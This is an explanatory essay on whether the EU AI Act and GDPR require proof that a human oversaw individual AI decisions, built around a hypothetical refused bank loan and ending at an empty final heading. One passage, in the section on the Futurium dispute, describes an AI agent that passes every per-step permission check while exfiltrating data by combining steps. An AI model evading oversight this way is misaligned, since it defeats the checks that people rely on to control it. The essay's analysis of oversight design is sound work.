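# Proving human oversight of individual AI actions: when documentation of oversight design is enough and when it is not

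## What separates documented oversight from exercised oversight?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene to reduce the risks of using it for a particular task. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires such oversight for the systems it calls high-risk.

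An organisation can support a claim of oversight with oversight design documentation or action-level evidence. Oversight design documentation describes how people should oversee a system, covering its controls, interfaces, roles, training and instructions. Action-level evidence consists of records from which an outsider can establish what human authority existed over a particular decision or action, and whether anyone used it. Human authority is an identified person's recognised power to permit, refuse, change or stop an action, within a stated scope and time.

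### A refused loan

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company. A woman applies online for a loan, the system scores her below the bank's cut-off, and the bank sends her a refusal letter. The bank's file on the system describes a trained reviewer and an override button that reverses a refusal. Six months later, she writes to ask whether any person had power over her refusal and used it.

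Regulators have fined companies in real cases similar to this invented one. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, announced in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) a fine of €492,000 against a financial company. Algorithms had refused several customers' credit card applications without human intervention, although the customers had good credit, and the company did not properly answer them when they asked why. An earlier case in Berlin ended in a fine of €300,000, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The bank had given a refused applicant general information about its scoring procedure but nothing about his own case, according to *Bank must pay fine due to GDPR violation*, by the law firm MTR Legal. Both companies were fined for poorly explaining automated decisions. The invented bank also claims that a person oversaw its system, but a general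 description of that person would tell the applicant about as little as the Berlin applicant was told.

Most of the vocabulary comes from the Act. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction, recommendation, decision or piece of content. The software company is the provider because it developed the system and put it on the market under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in its business. The applicant's score is the output, the refusal is the decision based on it, and sending the letter is the action that carries out the decision. A person may have power over only some of these. For example, a clerk who can hold back the letter may not be able to grant the loan. The line between output and decision can also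 shift, since the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision (Baum and Laux, 2026, *Constitutive vs. Corrective*).

The Act applies its full set of safety and oversight requirements to high-risk systems. Its list of these systems, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes it, includes those "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons". The requirements do not bind the bank yet. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that an amendment moved their start for standalone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so the Act's oversight duties apply to the refusal only if it happens after that date.

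Before it sells such a system, the provider writes instructions for use and technical documentation that explains how the system works and how it meets the Act's requirements. The provider also carries out a conformity assessment, or has an outside body do so, to demonstrate whether the system meets those requirements. It may rely on a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Those who follow the standard are presumed to comply. All of this is finished before the applicant fills in her form, whereas the log, an automatic record of events in the system's operation, grows as her application is processed.

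### Four claims about one refusal

When the bank says that its credit scoring is under human oversight, it could be making any of four claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | People can oversee the system. | Technical documentation, instructions for use, and a test in which the override button reverses a refusal |
| Organisation | The bank assigned competent people to do so. | The reviewer's appointment and job description, training records, and staffing and workload figures for the period |
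| Opportunity | Someone could have stopped this refusal. | Facts about the day: who held the power to reverse it, whether that person was at work and had the application on screen, and how long remained before the letter left |
| Exercise | Someone considered this refusal. | Traces of a person opening the application, what that person saw, and what he or she decided and why |

The bank's file can prove how oversight was designed and much of how it was organised. It cannot prove that anyone exercised oversight in the applicant's case, because the bank compiled it before she applied and it contains nothing about her.

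Even if the provider delivers a clear screen and a working button, the bank can leave the reviewer's post empty. The oversight requirement in the European Commission's text of *Article 14* covers how the provider designs and supplies the system. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that deployers control much of the rest, including who reviews decisions, how much time and training reviewers get, and how the organisation measures their productivity. Article 26 of the Act separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that assigned a reviewer who cannot read a credit file would not meet this duty, even if the system itself were well designed.

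Suppose the bank has done all this. Its reviewer is an experienced credit analyst who has trained on the system's known errors, and her job description gives her the power to reverse refusals. But the system scores applications overnight, the letters go out at six in the morning, and she starts work at nine. The organisation claim is true, yet nobody could have stopped this refusal before it went out. The same would be true if she had been on leave without a deputy, or if her power covered loans only up to €10,000 and the applicant wanted €15,000.

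The overnight schedule removes the intervention window, the time during which a person could still stop or reverse a particular action. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026), whether a human could intervene depends on whether someone had both authority and a usable window at the decision point. A log that records only that an action occurred, when, and whether the rules permitted it shows neither. Gaube and colleagues add conditions besides time, including the overseer's skill, her willingness to act and the burden of intervening. The point at which the window closes is also debatable. A bank can reverse a refusal after sending the letter, but by then the applicant may have lost the flat she wanted to buy.

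The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives a real example of the gap between documented and exercised oversight. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Client advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides. Where managers prohibited them, advisers had documented authority to change a job seeker's category but could not exercise it.

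How much the bank can infer from the fact that a letter went out depends on the reviewer's role. With a human in the loop, an action cannot proceed until a person has decided on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Baum and Laux call the first arrangement a gate and the second a switch. If the bank's reviewer is a gate and the software enforces this, a sent letter implies that somebody clicked "yes". If that person could also have clicked "no", the bank can more or less infer that they had the opportunity to oversee the decision, but not whether they used it. If the reviewer is a switch, the system sends the letter by default, whether she read the application and agreed, never opened it, or was locked out of the system that day.

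An override button suggests that the reviewer can intervene but doesn't have to approve each decision, yet the bank's file may well describe the reviewer as "in the loop". DLA Piper warns that a governance document can say this of a reviewer who has little time, information or practical authority. Even requiring a person to approve every decision does not guarantee oversight. On Baum and Laux's account, someone who gives that approval without genuine judgment is in the loop but is not an overseer.

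A reviewer may have the opportunity to oversee a decision and not use it. If the letters went out at noon instead, the refusal would sit in the reviewer's queue for three hours. She would have the power to reverse it, but she could still clear the queue without opening it. Australia's Robodebt scheme failed in much this way. Between 2016 and 2019 it compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, and the EDPS acknowledges that they had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system. But many processed the notices without proper review, under internal policies and targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

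A reviewer can also open every application and still add very little. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. A bank reviewer who sees a low score and then reads the application for reasons to refuse it has considered it in some sense. It is harder to decide how much thought should count as exercising oversight than to establish whether she opened the file.

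Exercised oversight is hardest to prove when the reviewer agrees with the machine. Reversing a refusal would prove that she exercised oversight, but if she lets it stand, an outsider cannot tell whether she reviewed it carefully or nobody read it. Baum and Laux put this in causal terms: when an output does not need a person's endorsement, watching it and deliberately not intervening makes no causal difference to it, even though much of good oversight consists of such watching.

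Statistics on how often reviewers override a system are limited evidence of oversight in a particular case. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could reflect a good tool or passive officers, and DLA Piper gives the same two explanations for a near-absence of overrides. Even if the bank could determine which explanation fits its own reviewers, it would have learned about its reviewers in general, not about the one refusal the applicant asked about.

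Even if the bank could prove that someone considered the application, it might still have treated the applicant unfairly. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments, which the EDPS also reports, with 1,400 professionals on recruitment and lending decisions. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system built to reduce bias than from one that was not, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

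Evidence for the later claims supports the earlier ones much better than the reverse. Suppose the bank has a record that its reviewer opened the application at 10:40, wrote two lines about the applicant's income and confirmed the refusal, with the power to reverse it and more than an hour left before the letter went out. That would be good evidence of exercise and opportunity, and it would also show that the bank had a reviewer and that her screen worked that morning, though not that she was well trained. Her overrides in other cases that week would be weaker evidence, because they would only make it likely that she could have acted in this one. No amount of design documentation would support the claims of opportunity and exercise as well as this record supports the earlier claims.

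A fuller description of the procedure would not change this. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the architecture of oversight, a static model of its components, from its process, in which people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Their template asks organisations to describe both, but a description of the process does not show that oversight was exercised. A bank could describe its process perfectly and still have no record of oversight for this applicant.

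The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, covers more of how oversight is used in practice. Alongside a documented governance framework, staff training and a maximum workload per shift, it lists decision logs, a record of every override and the average reaction time of operators. Of these, only the decision log could help the applicant, because the average doesn't show how long an operator spent on her refusal, and the override record leaves out every refusal that stood.

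### The dispute

People who work on the Act disagree about whether it requires more than the bank's file. In April and May 2026, two of them argued the point on Futurium, a discussion site run by the European Commission. Sirkkavaara (2026), in *Article 14 at runtime*, discussed agents, AI systems that carry out tasks through actions such as calling software tools or transferring funds. An agent with permission to read, export and delete data may pass every check on each step and still steal the data by combining the steps. He concluded that oversight of agents must leave evidence for each consequential action, and he pointed readers to Vaara, an open-source tool that produces such evidence.

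Remy Wehrung replied that accountability starts earlier, with who granted those permissions together and why. He wrote that regulators do not review every keystroke of every bank employee, and that permanent prior authorisation would destroy much of what makes agents useful. Sirkkavaara answered that banks do score every transaction and send a small fraction to a person. He argued that without evidence from operation, accountability for design is "governance-by-affidavit", in which the deployer vouches for itself and nobody else can check. Both men eventually accepted that evidence of design and evidence from operation complement each other.

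That is sensible engineering advice, but it leaves open whether a bank can satisfy a duty of human oversight by proving design and organisation, or must be able to prove for each refusal that someone had the opportunity to exercise oversight and did so. On one reading, the duty is to build and staff a system properly. A bank that proves it did this has complied, even if its reviewer missed this application, and it need not keep a trail of everything she looks at. On the other reading, oversight is there to protect applicants, and a bank that cannot show that anyone could have stopped this applicant's refusal has shown only that it had a reviewer. Janssen takes a narrower position. He does not claim that the Act prescribes any particular form of record, but he argues that a record cannot serve as evidence that effective oversight was possible in a given instance if nobody can recover the relevant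 authority and timing from it.

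## Does the EU AI Act require evidence for each decision?

For most high-risk systems, the AI Act does not expressly require proof that a person oversaw a particular decision. It requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer to assign competent people to oversee it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. Two people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it, and it must be possible to identify them from the log. A lawyer could still argue that the general duty implies some record of every decision. The duties start only in December 2027, so no court has had to decide this.

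The provisions that bear on the question concern the design of the system, the deployer's organisation or a single decision.

| Provision | Duty | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider documents how the system meets the Act's requirements. | Design |
| Article 12 | The provider builds in automatic logging. | Design |
| Article 13 | The provider gives deployers information about the system. | Design |
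| Article 14(1), (3) and (4) | The provider builds and supplies a system that people can oversee. | Design |
| Article 14(5) | Two people confirm each biometric match before the deployer acts on it. | Single decision |
| Article 26(2) | The deployer assigns oversight to competent people. | Organisation |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer monitors the system and reports risks and incidents. | Organisation |
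| Article 26(6) | The deployer keeps the logs. | Organisation |
| Article 26(10) | Police document each use of biometric identification after the event. | Single decision |
| Article 27 | Certain deployers assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. | Organisation |
| Article 86 | The deployer explains a decision to the person it affects. | Single decision |

### Article 14 and "any particular situation"

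In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14(1) requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Article 14(3) lets the provider use two kinds of measure, separately or together. It can build measures into the system, such as the override button in the bank's scoring software. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second analyst read every refusal above €10,000. Either way, the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. If the provider relies only on instructions, nothing in the system makes the bank follow them, so only the bank's own records could show whether a second analyst read the refusals.

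The fourth paragraph requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate," to understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation". This general rule comes closer than any other in Article 14 to addressing individual decisions. Suppose the scoring software let the analyst reverse refusals of loans up to €10,000 but not of larger ones. An applicant refused a €15,000 loan could object that nobody was able to reverse the output in her particular situation, and the provider could not defend itself by showing that refusals can be reversed for most applicants. The provider might cite the words "as appropriate and proportionate",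 but preventing the analyst from reversing the largest refusals seems neither appropriate nor proportionate.

Still, requiring an ability that covers every situation is different from requiring a record of every situation. A railway may have to fit an emergency brake that works on any journey without having to record who could have pulled it on each one.

The phrase also leaves the timing open. In the overnight example, the refusal letters went out before the analyst started work. If the provider's software sends each letter as soon as it has a score, and the bank has no way to delay it, the design prevents anyone from overriding a refusal before the letter goes out. If the bank chose when to send the letters, the provider may well have complied with Article 14, and the fault lies in how the bank organised its oversight. A provider could also argue that a correction the next morning is enough,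 because the text covers reversing an output as well as disregarding it.

### Documents and logs

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, restated that this documentation must show that the system complies with a group of requirements, including Article 14, and give authorities the information they need to assess this. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which smaller companies may supply on a simplified form.

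The provider writes the documentation before the system reaches the market, and therefore before any refusal occurs. If the provider can demonstrate compliance with Article 14 through that documentation, Article 14 can hardly require the provider to keep records of refusals. The documentation does, however, include a plan for monitoring the system after sale.

Article 13 covers the information that the provider gives the deployer. The bank needs this information to follow the instructions for use and carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. It could show an inspector that it had received all of this information without holding any facts about the applicant.

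The Act's logging rules come closer to covering individual decisions. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. These purposes do not include establishing who had authority over an output.

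For the refused loan, a log of this kind might record that the system processed the application at 02:13, gave it 480 points and compared that with a cut-off of 520. It is less clear whether the log must also record what the analyst did. There is a fair argument that it should include her overrides, since a run of reversed refusals for applicants from one district would be a good sign that something is wrong with the scores. The argument is much weaker for the refusals she let stand, which are the ones people complain about, because her agreement gives nobody a reason to suspect a fault.

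Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. The applicant wrote to the bank six months after it refused her application. If only the minimum period applied, the bank could have deleted the log just before her letter arrived. However, banks and other financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law must keep the logs as part of the documentation required by that law.

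### What the deployer owes

*Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to suitable people, but leaves them free to organise their own resources and activities when they implement the oversight measures the provider has indicated. The bank may therefore have one analyst read everything or five read samples, as long as it follows the provider's instructions and the analysts are suitable.

Deployers must also monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. This duty is to monitor the system, so a bank could watch the system's scores closely for errors and never check whether its analyst opens her queue. The Act adds little here for financial institutions, because a bank that complies with the internal governance rules of financial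 services law counts as having met the monitoring duty.

The impact assessment under Article 27 also covers how a system is used, rather than individual decisions. The 2026 amendment allows deployers to cite parts of their data protection impact assessment in it, and requires the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, to develop a questionnaire to simplify the work. The bank's completed questionnaire would describe how it uses the credit-scoring system, and would be the same for every applicant.

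Practitioners who stress evidence tend to mean evidence about systems. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant who prepares deployers for the Act writes that the real test will be whether an organisation can show how each system "is used, monitored, logged and escalated" over its lifecycle. That requires much more than a policy document but less than proof about each decision. A bank could supply most of the evidence for that test with rosters, monitoring reports and a sample of logs.

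### The right to an explanation

One provision outside the biometric rules concerns individual decisions. The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the bank refused a woman a loan, she would have a good case for an explanation.

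She could then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This article gives her no right to learn who could have reversed the refusal or how long that person had to do so. But if the bank replies that the score was only advice and an analyst made the decision, it is making a factual claim about her case, and it would be guessing if it had kept no record of the analyst's work.

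It is uncertain how far the right to an explanation under Article 86 will require evidence of human review. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. If so, a bank explaining a refusal could hardly omit whether a person had reviewed it, since the applicant needs to know whom or what she is contesting. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on the algorithmic society, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already provides an equivalent one. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

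### The biometric exception

The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification. If a camera system matches a face in a railway station to a name on a watchlist, Article 14(5) says nobody may act or make a decision based on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Article 12 also requires the logs of such systems to record, at a minimum, when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who took part in verifying the result. An inspector could therefore pick one match and identify the people who took part in verifying it. The Act has no equivalent list for credit scoring, recruitment or the other high-risk uses.

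Even this record does not have to include when each person confirmed the match, what they saw or why they confirmed it. The Act requires the two people to verify the match separately, but the minimum log would not show whether one clicked "confirm" two seconds after the other or simply did what the other suggested.

The two-person rule also does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Much of the use of these systems that worries people is by police and border authorities, so the rule could end up covering fairly little. Where the exemption applies, it is unclear whom the log would have to identify, because the logging rule refers to the two people required by Article 14(5).

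Article 26(10) partly closes this gap for "post-remote" identification, in which police search for a person after the event instead of live. When police use such a system for a targeted search in a criminal investigation, they must request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. But they must document every use in the police file, even if national law exempts them from the two-person check. Market surveillance and data protection authorities can ask to see this record, apart from sensitive operational data.

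### Two readings of the general duty

Under what might be called the capability reading, the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system, and proof of that ability is enough.

1. Article 14 requires providers to design, develop and supply systems in such a way that people can oversee them.
2. A person can have an ability without using it, and can use it without leaving a record.
3. Under Article 11, the provider demonstrates compliance with Article 14 in documentation that it writes before the first decision.
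4. The deployer must assign suitable people, and is otherwise free to organise their work.
5. Where the legislature wanted people to confirm every result and logs to identify them, it wrote this down, and it did so for one class of system.
6. The bank therefore needs no record of oversight for each refusal.

On the evidence reading, the duty cannot do its job without records from operation.

1. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system *effectively*, during use, in order to reduce risks that emerge in use.
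2. Whether they can do so depends partly on facts that arise only then, such as who was on duty, what that person had the power to change, and how much time was left.
3. Documents from before that time cannot contain these facts.
4. A requirement that no authority can check protects nobody.
5. Providers and deployers must therefore create and keep records of use that allow such a check.
6. Since overseers must be able to override the output in any particular situation, the records must make it possible to check particular situations.

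Much of the support for the capability reading comes from the contrast with biometrics. The argument, which lawyers call *a contrario*, is that the legislature knew how to require named verifiers and so chose not to require them for credit scoring. The documentation rule for police searches strengthens this argument, because it shows that the legislature also knew how to write a duty to record each use. The 2026 amendment adds little further support. It changed the Act in 43 numbered points and left Articles 12, 14 and 26 alone, but it was meant to simplify and delay the rules, so the legislature would not have been looking for record-keeping duties to add.

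A defender of the evidence reading can answer that the biometric rules impose two separate requirements. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them. The lack of a confirmation requirement for credit scoring means that a bank may refuse a loan without anyone's approval, but it doesn't establish that the bank may leave an inspector unable to find out whether its analyst could have intervened. For systems outside biometrics, Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose but doesn't list what the logs must contain, which leaves open whether they must include information about people.

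This answer is reasonable, but the three purposes of the logs concern risks, modifications and the operation of the system, and do not clearly cover the reviewer. One could argue that they do, because a credit-scoring system presents a risk when nobody is watching it. That argument is somewhat strained, and a provider who read Article 12 and left the reviewer out of the log would not have made an obvious mistake.

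The weakest step in the evidence reading is the move from records of use to records of every decision. An inspector who doubts the bank's oversight could test it without a record of every decision. She could look at staffing and workload, watch the analyst for a day, or add wrong scores to the queue and count how many the analyst catches. She might learn more about the oversight's effectiveness from those tests than from a complete set of approval records.

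But sampling can miss the cases in which oversight broke down. Suppose nobody was on duty for 2% of the bank's refusals. A random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), and the inspector would then miss the gap. Even if the inspector found it, the applicant would still not know whether her own refusal was affected. The phrase "in any particular situation" gives this objection some textual support, because an overseer who can override only 98% of refusals cannot do so in every situation.

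The bank does not need a special file for each refusal to meet this objection. If it keeps its duty rosters, a history of who had the power to reverse which loan decisions, and the time each letter left, an inspector can work out whether somebody could have stopped any given refusal. This comes close to Janssen's position that the authority and the timing must be recoverable from the record. The inspector still could not tell from these records whether the analyst read the application.

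*Constitutive vs. Corrective* makes the best argument for the capability side of that last question. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system consciously and intervene when necessary, who is in a position to do both, and whose role is to reduce the risks from AI substantially. By this definition, an overseer can intervene without taking part in every decision. A bank that had to prove a human act for each refusal would have to make its analyst approve each one, which would make her a necessary part of the process she is supposed to watch from outside. A rule meant to prove oversight could therefore weaken it, since Baum and Laux warn that combining the two roles brings conflicts of interest and automation bias, and may reduce the overseer's critical distance.

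This argument has limits, because Baum and Laux state that they do not aim to interpret the Act's own terms. Their caution is sensible. The Act's drafters evidently used "human oversight" more loosely, since Article 14(5), which falls under that heading, requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, and on Baum and Laux's account that is not what overseers do.

Their definition also gives some support to the evidence reading. It requires that overseers actually be prepared and in a position to intervene, and a bank can claim both in its file when neither is true. Baum and Laux also distinguish overseers by when they can act. Some can intervene before a particular output takes effect. Others review logs every week and adjust the system for the future, or set limits on its behaviour in advance. The weekly reviewer may do valuable work, but she could not have helped the applicant.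 If overseers must be able to override the output in any particular situation, weekly reviews alone should not satisfy Article 14, at least where an output takes effect at once and is hard to undo. To find out which kind of overseer the bank had, an authority will need evidence from the system's operation.

Baum and Laux suggest that where the front-line person is too close to the process, independent people could be added to review patterns across many decisions or check compliance. They would also need records, because they were not there when the decisions were made.

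The Act's wording supports the capability reading on whether a person must actually exercise oversight of each decision. Outside biometrics, no provision requires a person to look at every output, and a bank can hardly owe proof of something it had no duty to do. The evidence reading is more persuasive on whether a person had the opportunity to exercise oversight. Article 14 requires that ability to exist during use and in each situation, and a file that predates the refusal cannot show that it existed on the day. But this is far from establishing a legal duty to keep proof. The Act states no such general duty, and the 2026 amendment is consistent with there being none. It lets the AI Office order companies to retain the data and documents it needs to assess compliance for the systems it supervises, a power that would be less useful if everyone already had to keep them.

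All this concerns systems that produce one output at a time, such as a credit score. Sirkkavaara's argument for evidence about each action is based on agents, which carry out many linked steps.

### When the duties begin

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. According to the preamble, the rules were postponed because the technical standards, the guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late.

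Many high-risk systems will be exempt for longer, because the Act will apply to a system that reached the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the market. If the software company first sold its scoring system in 2025, a bank that buys an unchanged copy in 2028 would still be covered by the exemption, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would apply to the refusals the system produces. Lenders update their scoring models from time to time, so whether a model stays exempt may depend on which updates count as significant. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

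The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is part of Chapter IX of the Act, and the postponement covers only Chapter III, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an alert by the law firm White & Case. The right should therefore have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act except its prohibitions, and every scoring system in use in 2026 predates December 2027. Together, these rules seem to give the applicant a right that is formally in force but that she cannot yet use.

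### Guidance from the Commission

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, address which systems count as high-risk and whether a company can avoid that label by adding a human reviewer. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, it cannot, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose or the area in which a deployer uses it. Article 14 requires human oversight of systems that are already high-risk. The bank therefore cannot argue that its scoring system falls outside the rules because an analyst makes the final decision. The guidelines do not settle how the bank should prove that she makes it, because they only cover classification.

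The Commission has announced further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. The amended Act lists Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26 among their subjects, and these articles include the rules on oversight, logging and the deployer's duties. The guidelines would be the natural place to explain what records of use, if any, "effectively overseen" implies.

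Harmonised standards could matter even more in practice, because following them creates a presumption of compliance. The first, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated that month.

Consultation on the draft classification guidelines closed on 23 July 2026. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, from the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says there is no formal timetable. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects the authorities to start from the guidelines, and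 advises companies that depart from them to keep a record of their reasons.

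## Which laws already demand proof about a single decision?

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes closest to requiring proof that a person took part in a particular decision. It restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, so an organisation that says a person was involved may have to show this for the decision in dispute. EU payment law explicitly sets out what a bank must prove when a customer denies authorising a payment. EU trading law requires investment firms to name the person or algorithm responsible for each investment decision. All three laws already apply, whereas the AI Act's oversight duties start in December 2027.

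### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Although worded as a right, the article works as a prohibition, so it protects people who have never invoked it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

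The test applies to one decision at a time. Suppose the bank's analyst decides forty loan applications during the day and the software refuses another twenty overnight. Those twenty refusals are solely automated, however carefully she handled the other forty. A file that describes her job cannot show whether she or the software decided a particular application.

A bank can comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still need one of the GDPR's exceptions for solely automated decisions. An analyst who monitors the bank's refusals and could stop any of them may well provide the oversight that Article 14 requires. But if she lets a refusal go out without looking at it, she has taken no part in that decision, and the GDPR still treats it as solely automated.

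The GDPR also requires the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to "be able to demonstrate" that it follows the regulation's basic principles, including lawfulness (Article 5(2)). Article 24 extends this duty to the whole regulation. Neither article requires a record of each decision, so controllers have some freedom to choose their evidence.

If the bank concedes to the applicant that software refused her loan, it must show that an exception applied and that she could reach a person afterwards. If it says that its analyst made the decision, it needs evidence of what the analyst did with her application. Organisations have a good reason to prefer the second answer, because a decision with meaningful human intervention falls outside Article 22.

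### What regulators count as involvement

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has guidelines on when human involvement counts. As Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes them, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and oversight of the decision must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the system's output without any real influence on the result does not count as human involvement.

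Under the guidelines, the controller's data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks of a planned use of personal data, should set out how far people are involved and at what stage. This fairly modest record documents the design of oversight, so the bank could write it before receiving any applications.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, tried to make the test more concrete in a draft it published for consultation in March 2025. The draft recommends letting reviewers consider facts the algorithm lacks and giving them enough time for the kind of decision they are making, though it sets no minimum time. It also distinguishes formal authority from practical authority. In one of its examples, a manager gets an automated alert that an employee is underperforming and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has ever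 shown the manager how to change anything in the system.

Most of the checks it suggests concern reviewers in general. Organisations can count how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output, track complaints, or plant misleading data and see whether anyone notices. Its advice on training comes closest to addressing a single decision. It says reviewers should be able to justify accepting an outcome as well as rejecting one, but it doesn't say they must write the justification down.

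The draft also gives a reason to be careful about what to record. When Poland's employment services introduced their algorithm for sorting job seekers, the staff handbook said that the system recorded every change. Staff rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes. A trainer had warned them that the ministry would check their corrections and that they would have to explain themselves. DLA Piper describes a related imbalance, in which disagreeing with a system takes more justification than agreeing with it. If the bank's analyst had to give reasons only for reversing a refusal, she would have a reason to let refusals stand. Asking for a short explanation either way would avoid this, though it would mean more writing.

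Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens announced the final version of its guidance in *Better decision-making with AI* (July 2025), describing it as practical help for organisations. The guidance does not settle other disputed terms in Article 22, such as when an outcome is a "decision" and when it affects someone significantly.

Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is stricter about individual decisions. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it lists what a person should do and have for their involvement to be meaningful:

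- They review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome.
- They can influence the outcome.
- They have the discretion and authority to change it.
- They have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks.
- They take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. The AI Act may allow a bank to have its analysts read only a sample of refusals, but under the ICO's approach, every refusal outside the sample would be solely automated.

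The human involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision, while someone can still change it. Designing or building the system does not count, because it happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. An organisation therefore cannot argue that people controlled the refusal by choosing the cut-off score. The ICO does accept that a person can set a simple rule for software to apply, such as which payment cards a shop takes. A credit score is different because the system evaluates the applicant's personal information.

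The ICO adds that organisations "should keep a record of how the human was involved in the decision". Of the regulators' statements discussed here, this comes closest to a request for action-level evidence. But the ICO's guidance uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for what the regulator expects organisations to do to comply effectively. A bank without such a record would not automatically break the law, but it would find it hard to show that a refusal was not solely automated.

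### When the answer is "unknown"

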